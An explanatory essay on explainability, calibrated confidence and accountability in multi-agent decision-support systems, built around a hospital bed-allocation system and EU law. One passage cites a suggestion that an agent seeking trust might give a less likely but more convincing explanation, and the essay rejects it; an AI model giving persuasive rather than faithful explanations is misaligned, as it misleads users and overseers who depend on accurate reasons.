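# Explainability and user confidence in multi-agent systems used for decision support

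## Multi-agent decision support and the user's confidence in it

A decision-support system advises a person who has to make a decision and stays responsible for it. In a multi-agent decision-support system, several programs share the work. For example, one looks up records, another checks an option against rules, and a third searches for a better option. The person receives a single recommendation that depends on all of them.

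People often expect a multi-agent decision support system to explain its advice as well as give it. An explanation is information given to someone about why or how a result or action came about. In *RV4JaCa*, Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022) call explainability essential in artificial intelligence because it helps users understand a system's behaviour and can "inspire confidence in the final outcome". Inspiring confidence is a good reason for explainability only if the outcome deserves that confidence. An explanation can also make a wrong recommendation look right, and a user who is satisfied with the explanation may be unable to tell whether the recommendation is correct.

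### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is a program that pursues goals by choosing actions based on what it observes. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, sometimes with people among them, that interact to produce a result. Each agent controls some part of its surroundings, called its "sphere of influence". When these spheres overlap, an agent's best action depends on what the others may do, and the agent usually has incomplete information about the others. Every multi-agent system has an organisation, meaning roles and lines of authority that shape who sends what to whom, even if nobody wrote them down.

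For decades, many researchers have built agents on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent keeps explicit records of its beliefs (statements it currently treats as true), its desires (goals) and its intentions (plans it has adopted). The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. *Intentional dialogues in multi-agent systems based on ontologies and argumentation* (Engelmann, 2022) gives a short plan for explaining a claim. The trigger is a new goal of explaining the claim to another agent, the condition is that the agent's records contain an argument for the claim, and the action is to send that argument. Because all of this is stored as data, a programmer can later see which belief satisfied which plan's condition.

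In a language-model agent, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) does most of what the plan library does in a BDI agent. A written prompt sets the agent's role and task. The model then alternates between reasoning and acting, and can call outside tools such as calculators and search engines. Several of these agents cooperate by exchanging text. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the common arrangements: a coordinating agent hands out subtasks, or the agents exchange messages as equals, follow a prescribed sequence of exchanges, or criticise and revise one another's positions over several rounds. The agents have no table of beliefs to consult unless a designer adds one. Whatever led to an action lies in the prompt, the text so far and the model's numerical parameters. If a user asks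 for a reason, the model generates more text, which may not match what produced the action.

### The bed-allocation system

Staff who allocate scarce hospital beds have to follow many rules. A bed has to suit the patient's speciality, sex, age group and level of care, and some patients need isolation. For *A Conversational Agent to Support Hospital Bed Allocation*, Engelmann, Cezar and colleagues (2021) interviewed an employee who allocated beds at a 784-bed public hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The hospital's software showed which patients needed a bed and which beds were free, but the rules for matching them were in a separate document, which the employee had memorised. Mistakes often happened because someone overlooked a rule, and the patient could then be moved needlessly and have to wait longer. Staff at two hospitals nonetheless rejected the idea of a program that would allocate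 beds without a human decision.

The system developed from this work therefore advises an operator, the employee who allocates the beds. The operator types or speaks to a chatbot, and a commercial language service identifies the type of request. Six kinds of agent then handle the request.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Communication | Represents one user; passes on that user's requests and turns the reply into ordinary sentences with the help of templates |
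| Assistant | Collects information from the other agents, weighs arguments for and against a conclusion, and produces the reply |
| Ontology | Consults an ontology, a formal description of the hospital's categories and rules, to infer whether a bed suits a patient |
| Validator | Checks an allocation that the operator has drawn up and reports the rules it breaks |
| Optimiser | Proposes allocations with a solver for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value under constraints |
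| Database | Reads and updates the records of patients and beds |

The validator treats putting a patient in a bed as an action with preconditions. The bed must be empty, the patient must not already have another, and each further hospital rule adds a precondition. The optimiser tries to place as many patients as possible while keeping critical patients close to the nurses' office. After the validator reports, the operator can carry out the whole plan despite the broken rules, carry out only the part that breaks no rules, drop the plan, or ask for an optimised alternative. While the system runs, a monitor checks the order of messages between agents against formal rules.

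Hospital staff tried a research system, and the test with real data covered 80 beds and 45 inpatients. Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues say in *Diálogos de Intenções em Sistemas Multi-Agentes Baseados em Ontologias e Argumentação* that they limited the data in their user tests because the agents had difficulty with large numbers of stored beliefs.

### From a question to bed 201a

In an example from Engelmann's thesis, an operator needs a bed for Patient8, and a nurse who knows the allocation rules joins the conversation. The operator asks whether any female surgical bed is free, and the assistant queries the database agent, which returns bed 203b. When the operator announces this choice, the nurse objects that 203b is in a room with many beds and that Patient8 needs the smallest room with the fewest occupied beds. The assistant stores that restriction and records that it came from the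 nurse.

The operator next suggests the bed that another patient left the day before. The database agent identifies it as 202b, and the ontology agent infers that it is unsuitable. The operator asks why and is told that Patient8 is an adult, while 202b belongs to the adolescent age group. The operator asks why again and learns that an adolescent occupies 202a, in the same room. The nurse then makes an exception, allowing the two to share a room if they are of the same gender and need the same type of care. Bed 202b is still unsuitable because Patient8 needs intensive care and 202b is for minimal care.

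The assistant offers to look for another bed. It passes the nurse's restriction to the optimiser, which finds no bed. It then asks whether it may apply the nurse's exception here too, and the nurse agrees. Given both the restriction and the exception, the optimiser returns bed 201a. The operator receives the suggestion, with a note that it takes the nurse's exception into account, and books the bed for Patient8, who will leave the operating room between 19:00 and 20:30.

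Language-model agents have begun to take on related work. An outpatient clinic's schedule must balance patients' waiting time against the provider's idle time and overtime, and someone has to decide how much each should count. Boresta and colleagues assigned this decision to three agents prompted to act as intake staff, care provider and scheduler. Each agent rated the three criteria from 1 to 9 and revised its ratings over three rounds after receiving the others' scores, which in one version came with written arguments. The ratings became weights in an optimisation that chose the schedule. Deliberation could erase or even reverse the differences between the roles, while simply averaging the scores preserved them. This is a useful warning, although the clinics were synthetic and the model, Qwen3.5-4B, was a small one that runs locally, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest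 current models.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

The operator could, in principle, read every message that led to bed 201a. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, defines transparency as the availability of relevant information to an observer, so this access would make the system transparent. It would not make the system interpretable to that operator. Interpretability is the extent to which a particular observer can understand what they observe, and the messages are in logical notation, with entries such as "bed_is_care(202b,minimal)". A programmer might read a page of these and predict which bed the system will reject next, but most operators could not. The sentence "Patient8 is in intensive care and bed 202b is for minimal care" is an explanation because it gives someone who asked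 a reason selected from the record.

The term "explainability" is used in different ways. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, reserve it for the understanding that the user actually reaches, and they call a system transparent only if its account of a decision is easy to understand and identical to the logic that produced the decision. Their distinction between faithfulness and justification is more useful here. A faithful explanation describes what produced the behaviour, while a justification gives the user reasons to accept the decision, which need not be connected to how the system reached it. For example, if the chatbot had recommended 201a as a quiet bed near the window, that might be true and might persuade the operator, but neither quiet nor the window played any part in the choice.

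### Why each agent's reasons may not explain the result

Sometimes one agent's reasons are enough to explain a decision. For example, the ontology agent's rule on levels of care, together with two facts about Patient8 and bed 202b, fully explains why that bed was rejected.

Suppose the operator asks why the system suggested bed 201a rather than reporting that no bed was suitable. This question calls for a contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another. The database agent can report which beds were free, and the optimiser can show that 201a meets the constraints it received. But the optimiser had found no bed a moment earlier, when it had only the nurse's restriction, and it found 201a after receiving an exception. The nurse had granted that exception while discussing another bed, and the assistant had kept it, asked permission to use it again, and passed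 it on. This sequence of events answers the operator's question, and it appears only in the trace, the ordered record of messages and actions in one run of the system.

The assistant's closing message mentions the exception but not which requirement the nurse relaxed. A colleague who took over the shift and read only that message would not know it was the rule on age groups, which could matter a good deal if an adolescent were in the next bed.

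Woodgate and colleagues point out that the behaviour of a multi-agent system emerges from interactions, and that an observer cannot always infer it by examining the agents singly. The scheduling experiment shows how this might mislead a user of language-model agents. In the version with arguments, every agent justifies its revised scores in one sentence. All three sentences could look reasonable even if the team had lost the difference in priorities that it was set up to represent. Somebody has to compare the scores from before and after the deliberation to notice the loss.

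### Confidence, trust and reliance

An explanation might change a user's confidence, trust or reliance, which everyday speech does not clearly distinguish. Confidence is the user's belief that a particular result is right, such as the operator's belief that 201a is a suitable bed for Patient8. Trust is the user's willingness to depend on the system when an error would have bad consequences. An operator shows trust, at least in that kind of case, by being willing to let a patient leave surgery for a bed that nobody on the ward has checked. Reliance is whether the user accepts the advice. The operator relies on the system by booking 201a.

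An operator's confidence in a suggestion can easily differ from their reliance on it. One operator may feel nearly sure about 201a but still telephone the ward, because a mistake with an intensive-care patient would be serious. Another may doubt the suggestion but book the bed anyway, because it is late and there is nothing else to try. Studies can therefore learn little about what operators believe from bookings alone, and have to measure reliance separately from confidence.

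Confidence is warranted when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong, so raising it is not good in itself. For example, an operator might be 70 per cent sure of each of ten recommendations, eight of which are right. If adding explanations makes the operator 90 per cent sure of all ten, confidence has risen, but the operator is no better at picking out the two wrong ones. Explanations that left the operator 90 per cent sure of the eight right recommendations and 30 per cent sure of the two wrong ones would be useful, although average confidence would rise only to 78 per cent.

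Explanations should therefore be judged by whether they make the user's confidence better founded, not just higher. Faithfulness helps but is not enough. In the test with real hospital data, the operator asked to put a patient in bed 3132, and the system advised against it because the patient's coverage was for a ward and the bed was in the adult intensive care unit. The nurse then registered an exception. When the operator asked about the same bed again, the system replied that it was suitable because the manager had made an exception for this case. This explanation is faithful, as far as the log shows. From it, the operator learns that someone with authority overrode the rule, but not why the patient should be in intensive care. How much confidence the explanation supports depends on how far the operator already trusts the judgement behind the exception.

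An explanation can also be faithful to incomplete rules. In an earlier trial with invented patients, Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2023), in *MAIDS*, found that the chatbot's explanations sometimes did not match the reasons that mattered in the hospital, because the system lacked rules about infections and health plans, among other things. The two people who tried it were a bed manager with nine years in the post and a doctor who had helped write a manual on bed allocation used by many Brazilian hospitals. They could spot a missing rule, but a new employee would probably have found the same explanation convincing.

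## Why explanations are expected, and what each reason requires

Engelmann and colleagues call explainability essential because it helps users to "understand the system's behaviour" and inspires confidence in the outcome. Either effect can occur without the other. An operator who learns that the system has no rules about infections understands it better, but should be less confident in the bed it suggests for an infectious patient. Another operator may feel confident after months of good suggestions without knowing how the system picks a bed.

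The purpose of the understanding or confidence therefore matters. People want explanations for several purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

### Defending the decision

The operator who books bed 201a for Patient8 is accountable for the decision. If a ward manager asks why an adult is in a room meant for another age group, the operator needs to give reasons that are valid under the hospital's rules, not just say that the computer suggested it. For example, the operator could explain that a nurse with the authority to do so relaxed the rule on age groups and that the bed met all the other rules.

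These reasons need not describe how the optimiser searched. A justification, in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense, would be enough, provided that everything in it is true. But the operator's own conduct does need to be described, because leaving out that the nurse first granted the exception for another bed would give a misleading account of how the booking came about.

The operator must also receive the reasons before the booking. An explanation compiled after a complaint may help the hospital, but it cannot show that the operator had good grounds at the time. The operator also needs the time and authority to refuse. Someone who has to accept each suggestion within seconds isn't really deciding, and an explanation on file would mostly make it easier to blame them.

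### Catching errors

Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a neural network that scores how similar two pictures are. Most people cannot follow how it arrives at the score, but showing them the two pictures can serve as an explanation, because they can judge the similarity for themselves. An explanation meant to expose errors should likewise give users something they can check without trusting the system.

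In the hospital, this usually means the rule and facts the system used. If the chatbot rejects bed 202b because Patient8 is an adult and the bed is for adolescents, the operator can check the patient's chart and discover a mistyped date of birth.

A missing rule is harder to spot, because a rule that nobody wrote can't appear among the reasons. The operator would need a list of every rule the system checked. If the list covers speciality, sex, age group and level of care but not infection, an attentive operator might notice the omission.

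Reasons for choosing 201a also won't reveal that the system overlooked a better bed. The operator can quickly check one bed against the rules, but checking that no other arrangement would be better can mean comparing millions of them. Ten patients can be assigned to ten beds in 3,628,800 ways. The hospital uses an optimiser because nobody can make this comparison by hand, so the operator has to rely on tests of the optimiser to judge whether it misses better arrangements.

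Explanations can therefore help users catch errors when they know something the system does not, and when checking takes less effort than redoing the task. Explanations also have to be faithful. If the system gives a reason that played no part in its choice, the user may check that reason, find it correct and miss the actual mistake. Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions have had mixed results, as one would expect if these conditions often fail.

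### Bringing trust to the right level

A good explanation should lower trust as well as build it when the system is often wrong about something, such as which patients need isolation. Researchers often mention only the need to build trust. Rosenfeld and Richardson write that the information an agent provides "should build trust to ensure its decisions are accepted", and Woodgate and colleagues list end users as an audience that wants explanations to build trust and confidence.

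A little probability shows what this requires. Suppose that eight in ten suggestions are right, so that the odds of a suggestion being right are 4 to 1. After a convincing explanation, the odds should become:

new odds = old odds × (share of right suggestions with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong suggestions with one)

If 90 per cent of the right suggestions and 90 per cent of the wrong ones come with convincing explanations, the fraction is 1, and the operator should remain 80 per cent confident however good the explanation sounds. If only 30 per cent of the wrong suggestions do, a convincing explanation raises the odds that the suggestion is right to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. An unconvincing one should then reduce the operator's confidence to about 36 per cent.

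The bed-allocation chatbot uses sentence templates for its replies, so a wrong suggestion reads as smoothly as a right one. Language models also write fluently when they are mistaken. The style of an explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether a suggestion is right. An operator needs content that differs between good and bad suggestions, such as a note that the patient's record is incomplete or that the suggested bed depends on an exception.

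A track record may be more useful than reasons for deciding how far to trust the system in general. An operator who knows that staff overturned 30 of the last 200 suggestions for isolation patients has a fair idea of when to telephone the ward. Such figures are hard to collect because the hospital has to find out which suggestions were wrong, and nobody sees how the patient would have fared in a different bed.

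### Letting the patient contest the outcome

The patient never talks to the chatbot but has to live with the result. According to Woodgate and colleagues, people in this position want to know whether the decision treated them fairly and what could change the result. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that people who get no reasons cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for businesses from Austria's Sozialministerium, likewise says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

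A contrastive explanation works well for this purpose. Patient8 could learn that the system ruled out bed 202b because the records list "intensive care", and that an entry of "minimal care" would not have ruled it out. If the records are wrong, Patient8 would then know what to ask the hospital to correct. A list of messages between the agents would be much less useful.

But the hospital can't always give a full answer. If Patient8 asks why another patient got the single room, the true reason may be that patient's infection, which is confidential. The hospital can state the general rule and the facts about Patient8. Patient8 has to take the rest on trust or ask an independent body to check it.

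To affect the outcome, an explanation must also come while somebody can still change the decision. Patient8 was due to leave the operating room within hours, so an objection the following week might lead to an apology or a new rule, but it would be too late to get Patient8 the bed. In urgent cases, patients may benefit more from a ward nurse who can object on their behalf than from a written explanation.

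### Working out who was responsible

Several agents and two people contributed to the booking of 201a. If it turns out badly, each person can blame someone else or the software.

Woodgate and colleagues consider auditing especially important in multi-agent systems because it helps to determine which agents were responsible for an outcome. Auditing requires a faithful explanation, and a short one will rarely be enough. An investigator needs the trace, including what people contributed and which version of the rules was in force. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, find that existing methods for explaining language-model agents mostly cover isolated steps and cannot trace accountability through the whole process. They propose a standard record for each result, which would include a summary of the plan and the inputs and outputs of each tool. This is a sensible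 list of what to keep, but they have not tested it on a working system.

Even a complete trace only shows who did what. A program cannot answer for its mistakes, so when a trace shows that the assistant reused the exception, people still need to know who decided to let it do so. The hospital and its supplier need to agree in advance who answers for each agent's rules and data. How much blame each person deserves then depends on what they could have known, which the trace can help establish but cannot settle.

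### The case for relying on tests instead

Some people think these requirements are excessive, and that good evidence of reliability can justify using a system nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. London thinks they were right to do so because careful testing showed that the drugs worked. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. If people demand explanations and accept a less accurate system to get them, patients may suffer.

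This is a strong argument, particularly against using explanations to build trust. A plausible explanation of why bed 201a is suitable is weaker evidence than a long record of suitable beds. Explanations also have drawbacks. Engelmann and colleagues note that explaining a multi-agent system takes a lot of communication between agents and people, which adds another point at which the system can fail. Woodgate and colleagues warn that agents with more information may pursue their own aims more efficiently and make the overall result worse. Similarly, if hospital staff learn that the optimiser places critical patients near the nurses' office, some may start to exaggerate how critical their own patients are.

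One reply is that tests can miss errors that a person would notice in an explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives a well-known example. Models that learned from hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records, because doctors had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous, but it would have appeared accurate in a test on more records of the same kind. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models had rules that people could read. London could answer that a trial in which the model influenced patients' care would also have revealed the problem, and it probably would have, but patients in the trial might have died first.

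The amount of testing matters as well. Even if the bed-allocation system had placed all 45 inpatients in its hospital test correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming the cases were independent. Showing that errors occur in fewer than one case in a thousand would take roughly 3,000 placements without an error. Test results also become a little less relevant each time a hospital changes its wards, rules or software, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

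A further reply is that some disagreements about beds are about priorities rather than accuracy, and no test can settle them. Everyone agrees that aspirin should relieve pain, but people can reasonably disagree about whether to place as many patients as possible or keep a bed free for an emergency. They therefore need to know which priority the system follows.

London's argument succeeds against the idea that users should trust a system because it explains itself, but it is much weaker against the other purposes of explanation. A patient who hears that the system is right 99 per cent of the time still cannot tell whether their case is in the other 1 per cent, and reliability figures do not help an investigator find out who made a mistake. The bed-allocation system often does not have to trade accuracy for explanation, because the ontology agent applies written rules and reporting the rule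 makes it no less accurate. The trade-off is more serious for language-model agents, where a readable substitute might perform worse.

Medicines come with a leaflet about doses, side effects and who should not take them. A system that relies on tests would need a similar document stating what the tests covered and where the system is likely to fail.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a system classified as high-risk (the organisation that develops it) to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain the output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people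 overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, if the deployer based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The deployer must then give ["clear and meaningful explanations"]() of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

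According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, this will probably not change much in practice, because data protection law already contains a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

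On a plain reading, though, hardly anyone can use Article 86 yet, although a court might disagree. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 either. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that enter service before then, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

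Data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, which in effect means a faithful explanation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a contrastive explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

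### What the law would mean for the bed-allocation system

None of this binds the Brazilian hospital. If a hospital in the EU used the same system, its duties under the AI Act would depend mainly on whether the system was high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department among the high-risk uses of emergency services and triage, but exclude one that estimates healing times for managing rooms and beds. Their examples on public services also count a system that shares out limited hours of home care as high-risk, because it affects who gets essential care.

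Finding a suitable bed for a patient the hospital has already admitted seems closer to the healing-time example. Deciding who gets a bed when there are too few, as the optimiser may do on a busy night, is closer to the home-care example. The hospital would need legal advice on this, since the examples come from a draft and none matches the system exactly.

Under the European Commission's draft, adding a human decision-maker does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The draft also treats agents that jointly influence a decision as a single system, so a supplier could not avoid that class by arguing that the database agent only looks up records.

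If the system is high-risk, the supplier must document its limits, which would include the missing rules on infections. The hospital must put capable people in charge of it. A patient seriously affected by a booking could ask what part the system played and why the hospital chose that bed. The hospital would not have to hand over the optimiser's code or every message between the agents. These articles also do not give the operator a right to a separate explanation of each suggestion, although Article 14 would be hard to satisfy if operators could not interpret what they saw.

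If the system is not high-risk, Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not apply to it. The right in case C-203/22 would probably not help the patient either, because it concerns decisions made by a machine without meaningful human involvement, and here the operator decides. This could change if operators routinely accepted the system's suggestions. In an earlier case, from 2023, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it heavily.

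Language-model agents would make compliance harder. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk system cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to begin by listing everything their agents do, all the data they handle and every other system they connect to.

### Which explanation serves which purpose

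| Purpose | Who needs it | Explanation that serves it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending the decision | Operator | True reasons that count under the hospital's rules, including any exception and who granted it | The reasons come before the booking, and the operator is free to refuse |
| Catching errors | Operator | The facts and rules behind the suggestion, with a list of all the rules checked | The operator can check them with less effort than redoing the task |
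| Bringing trust to the right level | Operator and managers | The track record for similar cases, known gaps, and any warning signs in this case | Wrong suggestions look different from right ones, and the hospital learns which were wrong |
| Contesting the outcome | Patient | The system's role, the main grounds, and which different facts would have changed the result | Someone can still change the decision or put the harm right |
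| Working out who was responsible | Managers, auditors and courts | The full trace, including people's contributions and the version of the rules | The trace is complete, and a named person answers for each agent |

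## Finding out what each user needs to know

People who use explanations for the same purpose may still need different information. Two operators may both want to catch errors, but one may know every isolation rule while the other is new to the job. Designers have to find out what users already know and what puzzles them, and they should do so before building anything, because an agent can't report information that nobody programmed it to record. The bed-allocation system was developed from an interview with one employee, and a later trial revealed that it still lacked some rules on infections.

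### What people want when they ask why

Designers often rely on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. Miller (2017) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that this is a mistake, because the people who understand a system best are poorly placed to judge what will help everyone else. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

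The most important finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want a contrastive explanation. Miller calls what happened the fact and what the person expected instead the foil. People often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than let Michael open it". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is a closed door. It doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is also a reason to do that.

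The right answer to "Why 201a?" also depends on what the operator expected. If the operator expected bed 203b, the answer is that the nurse wanted a smaller room. If the operator expected to hear that no bed was suitable, the answer is that the nurse made an exception. If the operator thought another patient should have had 201a, the answer is how the optimiser ranks patients. A chatbot with one standard reply will satisfy at most one of these operators.

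Miller also reports the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber's classification of contrasts, which helps to show what a system has to record. A question may compare two properties of one thing (why is 202b unsuitable rather than suitable?), two things (why does Patient8 have a bed while another patient is waiting?) or one thing at two times (why is there a bed now when there was none a minute ago?). The system can answer the first question from a rule and two facts, but it needs both patients' details for the second and the trace for the third.

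A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for a full explanation, because the answer only has to cover the differences. In Miller's example, a program that classifies pictures of small creatures can explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" by citing six legs instead of eight, without mentioning eyes or wings. But this depends on identifying the foil, the alternative the person had in mind, which here is the spider. Designers can collect likely foils in advance by going through recent allocations that surprised staff and asking what they had expected. People mostly ask about events that seem abnormal to them, so this should turn up many of the questions that matter.

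People also rarely expect a complete list of causes, and are content with one or two. Explanation is a social exchange in which the person explaining adapts the explanation to what they think the listener already knows, and the listener can ask again. Miller therefore does not count a printed chain of causes as an explanation, even if it is complete and correct.

Miller describes what people ask for and find satisfying, which is not always what makes their confidence better founded. For instance, Miller reports that people find causes more convincing than probabilities, but an operator also needs to know the system's track record. Miller also suggests that if the aim is to gain trust, an agent might sometimes do better to give a less likely but more convincing explanation, which would be a bad idea in a hospital.

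### Questions that arise with several agents

In most everyday explanations, one person knows why something happened and tells another. In a multi-agent system, it may be that no single agent has the information needed to explain what happened, as with bed 201a. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of language-model agents, points out that methods for explaining a single model do not directly address this problem.

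Users may therefore need to ask who contributed what, and what information each contributor had. The optimiser receives only the constraints that the assistant sends it, not the conversation behind them, so if the assistant misstates the exception, the optimiser will solve the wrong problem without making any error of its own.

It is also useful for users to know whether the agents disagreed. A bed that every agent supported may deserve more confidence than one that some agent objected to, but only if the agents had separate grounds for their support. Three agents that run on the same language model may agree because they share a mistake.

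Other questions are about what the agents assumed. If the assistant had reused the nurse's exception without asking, nobody would have noticed from the final message.

A check can also be missed because no agent is responsible for it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) includes a hospital planning exercise in which a bed becomes dirty when a patient leaves and counts as free only after someone cleans it. A system whose database shows only whether a bed is occupied would offer the dirty bed as soon as the patient left. Each agent could do its own job properly without any of them checking that the bed was clean, and the operator might reasonably assume that one of them had.

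Finally, users need to know what the system cannot do at all. For example, it cannot detect that the patient in the next bed shouts all night, and a new operator would not learn about this limitation from even the most detailed explanation of how the system chose 201a.

### Four dimensions for checking the list

A list like this is easy to leave incomplete. Woodgate and colleagues describe four dimensions along which people's needs vary, and designers can use them to look for gaps.

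The epistemic dimension is the observer's standpoint. A hospital director looks at the whole system from outside, while a nurse takes part in it and sees one conversation. The functional dimension covers the system's properties and how it makes decisions. In the hospital, some decisions come from written rules and others from an optimiser, and the two kinds need different explanations.

The temporal dimension concerns whether a user is asking about the past, present or future, and whether their understanding has to keep up as the system changes. The questions above are all about a recommendation that already exists, but a ward doctor may care more about what will happen tonight if another emergency arrives. Needs also change with experience. An operator who has learned to predict the system well will want fewer explanations than a beginner.

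The social dimension concerns who is observing whom, whether they are individuals or groups, and whether they observe once or repeatedly. The day and night shifts may need a shared account of an exception, even though only one operator was there when the nurse granted it. A group's behaviour can also need explaining. Woodgate and colleagues suggest explaining a group that acts jointly, such as a committee, by its intentions, and a collection of individuals by the history of what caused their actions. If six separate bookings leave a ward without an isolation bed, nobody intended that result, so asking for the reason behind it would be misleading.

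The dimensions are best used as prompts for an interviewer. Woodgate and colleagues derived them from earlier literature rather than from tests with users, and designers cannot tell from them which needs matter most.

### What builders mean by transparency

People who work with these systems disagree about what they want to see. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology organisation who had built multi-agent systems from language models and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had non-technical ones, such as product manager or designer. The researchers recorded nine hours of interviews and sorted the comments on transparency and on the systems' abilities and limits into themes.

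For some participants, transparency meant telling users about the system's limits. One remarked that products list what they can do but very rarely what they can't. Another participant thought it was too early to offer transparency to ordinary users, and wanted developers to see the inner workings to find bugs. Others meant open code that lets outsiders reproduce a result, documents about training data, or a log for auditors.

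They also disagreed about form. One participant wanted to scroll through the agents' messages as in a group chat if the agents communicated that way, and to see a diagram if they followed a business process. Another objected that the interface need not be a chat just because the agents talk to each other. A third complained that agents talk so much that they are hard to follow, and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part.

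Naik and colleagues sort these wishes into transparency for developers, for users and for governance, and note that they can conflict. Details that help a developer may overwhelm a user, and a summary that suits the user may leave out what an auditor needs. When someone at the hospital asks for "more transparency", the designer has to ask what that person would do with the information before turning the request into a requirement.

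The "catch-22" in the title comes from a participant who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust, but said that potential adopters first want proof that the system works. Transparency then gets attention only once an organisation depends on the system. Another participant said that developers, too, usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, the records needed to explain the failure may not exist.

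The study is good evidence that the word has several meanings, since even 13 people in one organisation used it in different ways. It is much weaker evidence about what end users need, because all the participants had built such systems and were partly guessing when they said that users want short summaries. A related paper, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025), describes builders who thought of their agents as teams and worried about errors passing from one agent to the next. It is also based on 13 interviews at Microsoft, apparently the same ones, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

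### What job seekers wanted

Job applicants are more like the patient, because other people's decisions affect them and they rarely hear the reasons. Before designing the agents in *Let's Get You Hired*, Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025) asked four job seekers what they needed. Each spent about an hour trying existing chatbots, describing their difficulties and sketching a better tool. They later commented on a rough prototype.

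The researchers based the agents on what participants asked for in these sessions. Participants wanted to know how a recruiter would see their application, so the researchers built a recruiter agent that gives critical assessments. Participants also wanted encouragement and help with interviews, which a mentor agent provides. One participant suggested another AI to moderate when the two disagreed, so the researchers added a moderator that combines their answers.

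Another 20 job seekers then tried the system during interviews that lasted about 45 minutes. Each uploaded a CV and a job advertisement, received a score for how well the two matched, and asked questions. Sixteen valued the clear account of how their profile fitted the job, and 13 valued having both the recruiter's and the mentor's view. Nine of those 13 found the recruiter's criticism more useful. Six participants wanted more detailed explanations.

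Participants rated their trust in the system about 30 per cent higher than their trust in conventional hiring. This is weak evidence that the explanations were good. Participants compared the system with their memories of past applications, as Bhattacharya and Verbert acknowledge, and someone who remembers unexplained rejections would probably rate any considerate feedback more highly. The system also had no part in an employer's decision. It explained its own estimate of each participant's chances, and nobody checked whether that estimate was right.

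Eighteen of the 20 people based their trust on the system's account of how they matched the job, which often agreed with what they already thought of themselves. Comparing the two is a sensible check for people who know their own careers, and they could correct the system when it left out a skill listed in the CV, as it sometimes did. A bed manager has no such knowledge of Patient8 and could easily miss the same kind of error.

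The match score in the study was the average of the recruiter and mentor agents' scores, so 75 could mean that both agents gave 75, or that one gave 95 and the other 55. Users who saw only the average would not know whether the agents disagreed. The system also advised one participant to take a PhD, which was out of the question because he had a family to support. It had assumed that he was free to study for years, and he could easily have corrected that assumption if the system had stated it.

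### How to ask, and what the answers are worth

How designers ask users what they need explained affects what they learn. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared interviews, focus groups and a survey about the same personnel software at a German IT consulting company. When people first answered freely and then saw a checklist of possible needs, interviews produced 14.8 different needs per person, focus groups 4.5 and the survey 1.9. The survey still collected the most in total, 364 against 133 from the interviews, because 188 people gave usable answers. Only about 25 needs came up in both the survey and the interviews, which is a good reason to use both.

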